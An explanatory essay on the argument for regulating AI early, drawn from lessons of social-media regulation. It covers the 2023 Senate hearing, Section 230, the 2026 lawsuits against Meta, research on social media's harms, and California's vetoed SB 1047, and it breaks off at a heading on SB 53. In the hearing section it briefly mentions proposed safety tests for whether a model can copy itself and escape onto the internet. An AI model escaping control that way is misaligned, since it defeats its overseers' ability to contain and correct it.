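# "Don't repeat the social media mistake": the argument for regulating AI early

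## The argument and the Senate hearing of May 2023

Lawmakers and campaigners who say "Don't repeat the social media mistake" argue that legislators should write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now, without waiting for proof of harm. They hold that governments left social media companies alone for too long, that the damage then became hard to undo, and that AI is heading the same way.

Set out in steps, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

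1. Governments regulated social media too late, and harm followed.
2. Waiting entrenches both the harms and the industry's power.
3. AI is like social media in the relevant respects.

So lawmakers should act on AI before its harms are evident.

Entrenchment here means the process by which a product's users, its makers' wealth and lobbying, and court rulings make later rules harder to pass or less effective. The argument depends on it, because if late rules worked as well as early ones, a legislature could watch AI for ten years and step in when it had to. The argument depends just as much on AI being like social media, since otherwise the history of one technology is no guide to the other. A critic can therefore share every regret about social media and still reject the conclusion by disputing either premise.

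The argument had its most prominent airing on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law called three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longtime critic of AI research methods. The idea was already circulating in Congress. In March, the MIT researcher Aleksander Mądry had told a House committee that he hoped the country would not use "the same playbook we used for social media," according to Courthouse News' *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation*.

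### Section 230

The senators kept returning to Section 230, a 1996 US law under which courts generally do not treat online platforms as the publisher of what their users post. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared the platforms to a company whose billboard carries slander. You can sue the person who slandered you, he explained, but Congress decided that you could not sue the billboard company. The statute has no end date, but Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, recalled that Congress had meant to shield a young industry from liability "for a period of time."

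Section 230 is an odd example of acting too late, because Congress passed it eight years before Facebook existed. The senators regretted that this early law gave companies too much protection and that Congress then failed for so long to revise it. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, blamed both the law and delay. "We shouldn't repeat the mistakes of Section 230," he told an interviewer that day, in Spokane Public Radio's *Congress is holding hearings on how to regulate emerging AI technology* (2023). Two months later, in a speech that his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he said the mistake had been "to delay and disregard the danger." The danger of delay is a reason to legislate soon, but with care, because an early law such as Section 230 can be wrong and last for decades.

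### What each speaker contributed

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of what sounded like his own voice lamenting "what happens when technology outpaces regulation." He then revealed that voice-cloning software had produced the audio and ChatGPT had written the words. In his own remarks, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that Congress "failed to meet the moment on social media" and that the results were online predators, toxic content and the exploitation of children. He said Congress now had a duty to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real." But in the same speech he listed AI harms that he said people had already seen, including voice cloning, impersonation fraud and housing discrimination. His position was closer to acting before the harms got much worse, which is easier to defend.

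The week before the hearing, Durbin's committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children through social media, an issue that he said had waited almost two decades for attention. He recalled that the government's instinct with online platforms had been to "get out of the way" and see what happened. Durbin said he was not sure he was happy with the outcome, and Altman replied, "Me, either."

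Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that Congress must not act as late on generative AI as it had on social media. He expected the consequences of AI, good and bad, to be orders of magnitude larger. But he also said that "we don't fully understand" the harms from social media, which is awkward for an argument that uses those harms as evidence.

Graham gave the most concrete example of harm. A mother calls a company to report that other users are bullying her child through its app. The company's terms of use promise to prevent bullying. She calls three times and gets no answer, the child kills herself, and the family cannot sue. Graham asked the witnesses whether they agreed that "we don't want to do that again," and Altman said yes. Graham gave no names or dates, so his example illustrates what Section 230 blocks but doesn't show how often such cases occur.

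Marcus argued that early mistakes become entrenched. "We acted too slowly with social media," he said, and many unfortunate decisions "got locked in, with lasting consequence." He did not say which decisions. He was more specific about AI, later arguing that a company that released a system to one million or ten million people could find problems in time to contain them, but a company that released it to a hundred million could not. This argument is about the speed of adoption and does not depend on what happened with social media.

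Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, worried about the industry's power. According to the committee's record, he called it "really terrifying" how few companies affect so many lives, and noted that Microsoft was backing OpenAI and Google was backing Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Altman agreed that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train true frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. He saw some benefit in that, since there would be fewer companies to watch closely. This concentration only partly supports the argument for regulating early. It existed from the start because of the cost of training, not because legislators waited, though waiting may give the leading companies more time to turn money into influence.

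Almost no one defended the comparison between AI and social media at length. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, imagined AI models "supercharging" the platforms' competition for attention. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, feared that AI companies would neglect languages other than English, as he said social media companies had done in moderating content. Marcus thought that chatbots might shape opinions more than social media can. Altman objected that AI "is not social media," and Marcus himself distinguished reproducing content from generating it. This distinction matters particularly for Section 230, because the law protects companies that carry other people's words, while a chatbot generates its own text.

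### One lesson, rival remedies

Nobody at the hearing defended the way Congress had handled social media, but participants agreed much less on what to do instead.

Graham wanted a licensing agency. Nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, he said, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it, and he proposed a body that could grant an AI company its license and take it away. Altman was enthusiastic. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, Altman offered these:

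- an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities;
- safety tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
- audits by independent experts.

Altman told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the easiest threshold for licensing would be computing power, but that he preferred one based on capability, such as being able to help create new biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems to come, not for the models of 2023. Marcus proposed a system modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, with a safety review before wide release and then a monitoring agency with the power to recall products. These proposals fit the argument's conclusion better than any others, because licensing would take place before harm occurred.

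Montgomery asked instead for what IBM called "precision regulation," rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Companies with high-risk uses would have to assess and disclose their systems' effects. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported her as saying that a chatbot that recommends restaurants poses very different risks from a system that makes decisions about credit, housing or employment. She told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, because existing regulators could start on present risks immediately. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono raised a more basic objection, that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. A law that sorts AI by use may therefore be hard to apply to a product that has no fixed use.

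The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took a position close to IBM's the same day. Its analyst Hodan Omaar called the licensing plan "seriously flawed" and argued that one agency for all AI makes as little sense as one agency for all human decisions, because regulators need to know the industry they oversee.

Hawley proposed a different approach, a federal right of action for anyone harmed by generative AI, including people who had received false medical or election information. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked Altman, who answered that he thought people could sue already. Marcus said that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example where someone produces misinformation wholesale. When Hawley asked whether litigation would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways it would.

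Hawley argued that the threat of lawsuits changes what companies do before anyone is harmed, and Blumenthal had said much the same in his opening remarks. This was Hawley's reply to the objection that his remedy seems a poor match for a call to act early, since a lawsuit comes after an injury. Lawsuits are also the remedy closest to Graham's story, in which the family could not get a court to hear them.

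The call to act early settled very little about what the rules should be. Senators who blamed Section 230 wanted victims to be able to sue. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep pace with technology, and he wanted a standing commission to cover both social media and AI. These proposals are compatible, and Graham was open to more than one, but each requires its own bill and draws its own opponents. Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said that industries come before Congress and favor rules, "but not those rules." He thought this industry's willingness was genuine.

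### Doubts in the room

Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume three things: that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that this may not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and hurting the technology, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He did not oppose legislation. But his first two assumptions matter to the argument for regulating early, because a legislature that acts before the harms are evident will usually know little about the technology. Durbin said the founders did not design the Senate for rapid change, but "just the opposite."

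Hawley doubted the proposed agency because, he said, regulators "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate," as had happened in the country for a hundred years. Marcus wanted an agency but raised the same danger when Welch asked about the risks. He said rules could amount to "greenwashing" while imposing a burden that only big companies could carry. Altman had already told Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on smaller startups.

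This is a serious problem for the premise about entrenchment, and none of the speakers fully addressed it. They treated delay as what protects powerful companies. But if Hawley and Marcus were right about capture, an early law can protect them too, and the companies best placed to shape it are those already advising Congress. Axios reported that around 60 lawmakers had dined with Altman the night before the hearing and questioned him for more than two hours. That does not show that he misled anyone, but it does show that lawmakers were learning about AI from the head of an AI company.

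Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" unless it also paid for scientific expertise.

### What Congress has done since

Blumenthal held further hearings in 2023. At one in September, he warned that AI, once released, would be "even more difficult to contain than social media" and said he hoped to present legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

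By early December 2026 Congress had not created a licensing agency, set general rules for high-risk uses, or established a federal right to sue AI developers, the remedies raised at the May 2023 hearing. It had passed a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

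Broader efforts stalled. A bipartisan House task force reported in 2024, and in 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a comprehensive proposal. Leaders of both parties showed little interest in these efforts, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Hawley's GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for children, was still a proposal in September 2026, although protecting children seemed to be one of the few areas where the parties agreed.

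Much of the quarrel was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Trump administration wanted it, while many Democrats and some Republicans who favor states' rights opposed broad bans on state rules. The parties' leaders in the House also disagreed about whether to legislate at all. After AI executives gave grim warnings in September 2026, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded immediate action. Speaker Mike Johnson expressed an attitude close to the one Durbin had regretted three years earlier, saying of the companies, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down."

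Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a research and advocacy group, told NPR that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists" while states acted. If he is right, entrenchment was already hindering AI regulation. But the delay also had more ordinary causes. Republicans disagreed among themselves, and Democrats preferred to wait for the November 2026 election, in which they expected to win at least one chamber and won both.

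## Whether social media was regulated too late

A government regulates too late when it could have prevented harm by making a rule earlier. It is easy to show that US rules on social media came late, harder to show how much harm followed, and hardest to identify the rule that Congress should have passed.

### The US record

Congress wrote its main laws on the subject before Facebook existed and has added little since.

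- 1996: Section 230 became law. A year later a federal appeals court held, in *Zeran v. America Online*, that it protected a company even after someone had complained about a defamatory post, and other courts largely followed.
- 1998: The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. It covers sites aimed at children and sites that actually know a user is a child.
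- 2000: The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, asked Congress for a general online privacy law. Congress did not pass one.
- 2018: Congress narrowed Section 230 so that victims of sex trafficking could more easily sue websites.
- 2022: A House committee approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it.
- 2024: The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) by 91 votes to 3. The House never voted on that either.
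- 2025: The Take It Down Act dealt with intimate images published without consent.

COPPA's age cutoff was a compromise. Edward Markey, who sponsored the law in the House, had wanted to cover older children. "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," he told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2019. The law also gave companies a reason not to find out how old their users were. The big platforms set a minimum age of 13 in their terms and for years mostly took users' word for their age. Two teenagers who sued Meta and Snap said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026).

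The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026). The House and Senate disagree about that duty of care. In June 2026 the House passed its own package, which Senator Blumenthal, KOSA's co-author, had already called "dead in the Senate." A Senate committee then approved KOSA unanimously in August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). By October lawmakers still had no agreed text, and one House Republican hoped to add a minimum age for social media after the election (Roll Call, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*, 2026).

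States tried to fill the gap, but judges blocked many of their laws on free-speech grounds. In May 2023, the campaigners Carlton and Neikrie wrote in *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media* that California's Age-Appropriate Design Code was among the most effective bills to date because it regulated how companies design products, not content. Four months later, a federal judge blocked it because it probably violated the First Amendment. In 2025, other judges struck down an Arkansas law on age checks and an Ohio law on parental consent. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

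Other governments were late too. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce risks to their users, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It began applying to them in August 2023, nineteen years after Facebook's launch. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep out children under 16, and within about a month companies had closed or restricted roughly 4.7 million accounts. Late rules can therefore still have a large effect, but neither case provides much evidence about early rules, and it is hard to find any large democracy that tried them.

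### The trials of 2026

While Congress argued, plaintiffs made faster progress in court. They got around Section 230 by suing over design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) explained. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Meta has appealed, and says teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app." The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had penalized Meta $375 million for harming children's mental health and safety. In August the judge there added $567 million and ordered Meta to improve its age checks and cap the hours minors spend on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal that ruling too.

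The largest result for minors was a settlement. On August 26, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026); later reports put the total at up to $18 billion. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours on weekdays, stronger age checks and limits on displays such as "like" counts. Most of the individual test cases were also settled or dropped. The next two teenagers chosen for trial after March settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled. The two plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial had settled with every defendant by early November, with Snap the last to settle, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

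Carlton and Neikrie wrote in 2023 that social media was "largely beyond accountability." That now looks too strong, since plaintiffs have won billions of dollars and real design changes under existing laws, including a 1970 New Mexico consumer protection act. Still, $17 billion is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the states got it sixteen years after Instagram's launch. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, complained that the 1970 law was written without companies of this size in mind. The law also set its penalties in 1970 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, the $375 million would have been $3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

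None of this resolves the scientific question. The Los Angeles jury decided that negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman, and a settlement involves no test of the evidence.

### How the platforms became entrenched

Social media is hard to quit in large part because of network effects. A social network is worth more to each user when more of their friends are on it, so a user who leaves alone loses out, even if they wish the product did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) measured this among US college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. This is a good reason to regulate, early or late, because a law can solve a kind of problem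 that individuals can't solve alone.

Network effects do not protect a company forever. MySpace had them and lost to Facebook. New competitors also complicated the FTC's attempt to correct an early decision. The agency let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued to undo the purchase in 2020, and lost in November 2025, when a federal judge found that Meta, now competing with TikTok and YouTube, held no monopoly. People who believe dominant companies become entrenched can argue that the FTC sued too late, while skeptics can argue that the market fixed the problem in the meantime.

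Meta's federal lobbying spending rose from about $350,000 in 2010, when the company was called Facebook, to about $24 million in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles companies' disclosures. Torrez expects the company's "army of lawyers and lobbyists" to fight new laws in Santa Fe and Washington. The effect of this spending on legislation is less clear. Ninety-one senators voted for KOSA despite it, and the House Republicans who held the bill up also had their own free-speech objections.

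Court rulings entrenched the platforms' position, in *Zeran* and later in the First Amendment cases against state laws. But an earlier law would have faced the same constitutional limits. In 1997, about sixteen months after President Clinton signed the statute that contained Section 230, the Supreme Court struck down the statute's main rules on indecent material but left the liability shield in place.

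Waiting also let the subject become partisan. In *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank noted that in 2015 almost equal shares of Democrats (74%) and Republicans (72%) thought technology companies were good for the country. After the 2016 election, Democrats came to want changes to Section 230 that would lead platforms to remove more content, while Republicans wanted changes that would lead them to remove less. An earlier Congress would have found it easier to agree, but the 2015 poll suggests that it didn't try because voters in both parties liked these companies.

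### What the studies found

The best-known experiment is by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. In the fall of 2018 they recruited Facebook users willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for up to $102, and randomly chose some of them to do it. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They became less polarized and knew less about the news. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

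Because the researchers assigned people at random, the effect is very likely real. But the experiment covered only adults, for four weeks, and each of them left Facebook while their friends stayed on it. If Facebook does harm by changing the social life around a person, logging off wouldn't let them escape that harm, and the experiment wouldn't detect it.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, came closer to measuring the effect on a whole community. Facebook opened to US colleges one group at a time from 2004, so they compared students' answers to a national health survey before and after it arrived, using colleges still without it as a control. An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The students were answering general questions about their health, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated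 to fit a theory. The study's weakness is that Facebook in 2004 to 2006 had no News Feed or "like" button, and its users were in college, not in middle school.

*Social Media and Adolescent Health*, a December 2023 report by a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. This conclusion reflected weak evidence as much as weak effects. The committee thought that some young people were harmed and others helped, and it recommended industry design standards and more access to data for researchers.

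Later work has mostly confirmed that average effects are small. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, run with Meta on about 35,000 users before the 2020 election. Six weeks off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations compared with a control group that took one week off. For Instagram the gain was 0.041, and it seemed to come mainly from women under 25. The paper describes that subgroup result as exploratory, but it fits the complaints about Instagram better than the average does.

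There is little experimental evidence on younger teenagers, and two large studies that followed children over time have conflicting results. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from age 9 or 10. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to rise the next year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict heavier use later. A University of Manchester team that followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 announced in January 2026 that it had found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression. Studies of this kind can show which change came first, but they can't rule out that something else, such as trouble at home, causes both.

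These results fall well short of showing that social media caused the whole decline in teenagers' mental health, but all of them are compatible with the more modest claim that it did some harm to many people and serious harm to some. The survey answers that Braghieri and colleagues used existed by 2006, but nobody published this analysis until 2022. If Congress had insisted on good causal evidence before regulating, it would have had to wait more than fifteen years after Facebook's launch.

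The privacy argument depends much less on effect sizes. A personality quiz on Facebook collected data from roughly 87 million profiles, and that data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found over 43 million violations in Meta's misleading statements about personal data, and in October a judge set a penalty of $25 billion, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). Meta is appealing and argues that the state proved no harm. But people who did not know where their data went had lost privacy, whether or not that made them depressed.

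### Whether anyone could have agreed on the rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation, disputed the premise that social media was regulated too late in January 2025. *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that people who wish Congress had acted early are imagining a law that nobody could have written. Policymakers still can't agree on whether platforms should have removed more controversial posts or fewer, or whether Congress should have banned targeted advertising if users then had to pay a subscription, so it is hard to see how they would have agreed twenty years ago, when they knew less. A law that did pass might also have backfired. ITIF's examples include the rules against online sex trafficking, which it says can endanger sex workers.

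Whether social media was regulated too late depends on what would have happened under an earlier law, and on content moderation ITIF seems right. The parties want opposite things from Section 230, and an early law would have picked one side's answer or produced a muddle. The fight over the House's 2026 package also illustrates the risk of side effects. Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt that its patchwork of age rules would push companies to check everybody's age, harming privacy and free expression.

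The objection is much weaker on privacy, where ITIF itself says that Congress "should have passed a national privacy law years ago." In 2000, four years before Facebook, the FTC asked Congress to write its four basic principles into law: notice, choice, access and security. Its report that year found that among randomly sampled sites that collected personal data, only about 20% followed all four even in part. There was no consensus on the proposal, as the commissioners split 3 to 2 and a new chairman dropped it in 2001. But the FTC had come up with a workable rule, and opponents defeated it.

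Children's design features fall in between. Attorneys general from both parties signed the 2026 settlement with Meta, so agreement on time limits and notifications is possible today. But they had press reports from 2021 about what Meta knew of Instagram's effects on teenage girls. A legislator in 2006 is unlikely to have come up with the same measures.

### Early laws that stuck

Section 230, which the senators had regrets about, and COPPA both suggest that "act sooner" is the wrong lesson, because an early law can itself be the mistake.

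Congress passed Section 230 to fix a real problem. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them, which gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Section 230 removed that reason, but Congress could not have considered then whether the same protection should cover an algorithm that chooses what a 12-year-old watches next. COPPA's age threshold of 13 has also stayed in place. The FTC updated its COPPA rules in 2013 and 2025, but only Congress can change the age.

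Defenders of the premise can reply that these laws did most of their damage later, because Congress failed to revise them once the platforms had changed. That is a fair reply, but I think it supports a modified premise, that the US was late to revise its rules rather than late to make them.

 

An early law therefore needs some way to force a second look, such as an expiry date.

### The 1990s as a success

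Many defenders of light regulation deny that social media was regulated too late. They think the US got the internet right and that AI policy should copy it. Their founding text is the Clinton administration's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), whose first principle was "The private sector should lead." Under the framework, where government had to act, it should aim for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment." Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, generalized this approach in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default."

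In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, promised a bill to let companies test AI under relaxed rules, modeled on what Congress and Clinton had done "at the dawn of the internet." The libertarian Cato Institute takes a similar position on AI but doesn't base it on the 1990s. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026), written after the 2026 midterms, called for "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation."

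The world's largest internet companies are mostly American, which is a strong point for the writers who defend light regulation, but it is uncertain how much of that success light regulation explains. The EU gave websites fairly similar protection from liability for their users' posts in 2000 and produced no company like Facebook, so access to capital and a single large market probably mattered too. The two camps are also partly measuring different things, since an industry can make a country rich and still mistreat some of its users. A policy that worked for online shops may not have worked for feeds aimed at teenagers.

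The 1997 framework was also less opposed to regulation than its admirers suggest. It preferred industry self-regulation on privacy, but added that if this failed to protect people, "we will reevaluate this policy." The FTC did so in a 2000 report and found that self-regulation had fallen short, but Congress left the policy unchanged.

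## Acting before the harms are known: SB 1047 and SB 53

Legislators who wait learn more about what they are regulating, but they may lose the power to act on what they learn. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." Researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many cite it without engaging much with the rest of his work.

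The dilemma is not by itself an argument for acting early. Control gets harder with time, which is a reason to hurry, but a rule written before the harms are understood may well miss them. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that people can correct later, for example by keeping several technical options open and not depending on a few very large installations.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that experience since the 1970s has been better than the dilemma suggests. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up, but regulators largely caught up. The article adds that catching up works only if the damage is not sudden or irreversible. The risks it lists as hardest for governments to manage include those that depend on how people respond to a technology and those from "diffuse, expansive, and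 weakly defined technological capabilities." The first description fits social media well, and the second fits general-purpose AI.

### What waiting is worth

The case for acting early depends heavily on what is lost by waiting, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a technology has probability *p* of doing 100 units of harm, and a rule imposes a burden equal to 10 units. If adopting the rule now would prevent all the harm, acting now has an expected value of 100*p* − 10.

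Suppose that waiting reveals whether the harm is real, but that by then lawmakers have only a 50% chance of passing a rule, and the late rule stops only 60% of the harm. They pay for it only if they need it and can pass it, so waiting is worth *p* × 0.5 × (60 − 10), or 25*p*. Acting now is better once *p* exceeds about 13%. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Acting now | Waiting | Acting now is better if |
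|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is costly, as above | 100*p* − 10 | 25*p* | *p* is above 13% |
| Waiting is costly, but any rule costs 30 | 100*p* − 30 | 15*p* | *p* is above 35% |
| Waiting is cheap: a late rule is certain to pass and stops 90% of the harm | 100*p* − 10 | 80*p* | *p* is above 50% |
| The early rule is bad: it stops 25% of the harm and lawmakers cannot revise it | 25*p* − 10 | 25*p* | never |

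If entrenchment is as strong as campaigners believe, a one-in-seven chance of harm is enough to justify an early rule. If legislatures can catch up, the chance must be better than even. If the early rule is bad and permanent, no probability of harm can justify it, and COPPA shows that early rules do last.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modeled a similar choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure it is safe.

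Most surprisingly, they find that when the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay gives up only a small part of the long-run benefits. They also find that where regulators cannot tailor taxes to each sector, banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls can help. They advise caution about these results, which depend on their assumptions.

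An especially important assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman is that society learns about the danger as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn only through use, so they learn nothing by delaying. Suppose, for example, that in each of two equally weighted periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. Someone who ignored learning would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below one third. But full use in the first period shows whether AI is harmful, and if it is, society can drop it in the second. Adoption is then worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below one half. If society cannot drop AI, there is again a case for caution, although Gans finds that some early use may still be worth its risk.

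Each assumption fits some of AI's risks. A laboratory can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon before anyone outside uses it, but such tests can't show what ten years of chatbots will do to teenagers' friendships. The case for early rules is therefore strongest where tests can detect a danger and nobody could undo the harm. Neither economic model includes lawmaking or lobbying, though. In both, irreversibility means that businesses can't switch back, so the claim that waiting makes laws harder to pass has to rest on historical evidence.

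### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, took up the argument in California in September 2023, when he introduced SB 294, an "intent bill," which lawmakers use to gather comments before writing the full text. In his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, he said that society "made a mistake" by letting social media spread before anyone had assessed the dangers or set up safeguards, and that repeating the mistake with AI "would be far more costly."

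The full bill, SB 1047, followed in February 2024. In its final form it applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have had these effects:

- Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training such a model.
- They would have had to test it for the ability to cause critical harm, such as helping someone to create a biological weapon or shut down the power grid, and take reasonable care to prevent that harm.
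- They would have had to be able to shut down any covered model still in their possession.
- The state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to take reasonable care.
- A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, updated which models the law covered and set standards for audits.

SB 1047 would not have required developers to get the government's permission to release a model. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) contrasted this with the licensing that Sam Altman had recommended to the Senate. Wiener was replying to Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, and cited Congress's failure to protect people from social media as a reason for the state to act.

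Other supporters used the comparison more freely. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote in the CalMatters piece *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation* that the unregulated growth of social media had led to "mental health crises, election interference and the erosion of privacy." The Los Angeles Times editorial *Why California should lead on AI regulation* said that lawmakers were "still playing catch-up" on privacy and social media.

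The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations officially against SB 1047. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, collected their complaints in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It said that the requirements were vague and would burden startups, and that developers could not foresee every misuse of their models. People who release models for anyone to modify feared liability for what others did with them. The group also objected to requiring developers to certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury, a provision the legislature later dropped.

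Eight members of Congress from California called the bill premature and criticized its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks." Lofgren objected that the standards it relied on did not yet exist. Wiener replied that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never legislate. Lofgren was worried about acting in ignorance and Wiener about never acting, which is almost exactly Collingridge's dilemma.

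These objections were to the bill's design and timing, and none addressed the comparison to social media. ITIF did answer that comparison directly, but only after the debate over the bill had ended.

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state should act early: "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." But he argued that by covering only the largest models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science."

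Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms are compatible, because a rule can be too strict for some models and fail to cover others. Newsom's demand for evidence is hard to satisfy, because nobody can collect statistics on a type of catastrophe that has not happened. A government that wants to act before one happens needs some other way to learn about the risk.

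Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, which also co-sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on the technology industry's "enduring power and influence." If she was right, the veto is an example of entrenchment. But the industry's influence was evidently not enough to stop AI legislation in general. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and Wiener had noted that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed other AI bills that session.

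### SB 53: disclosure first

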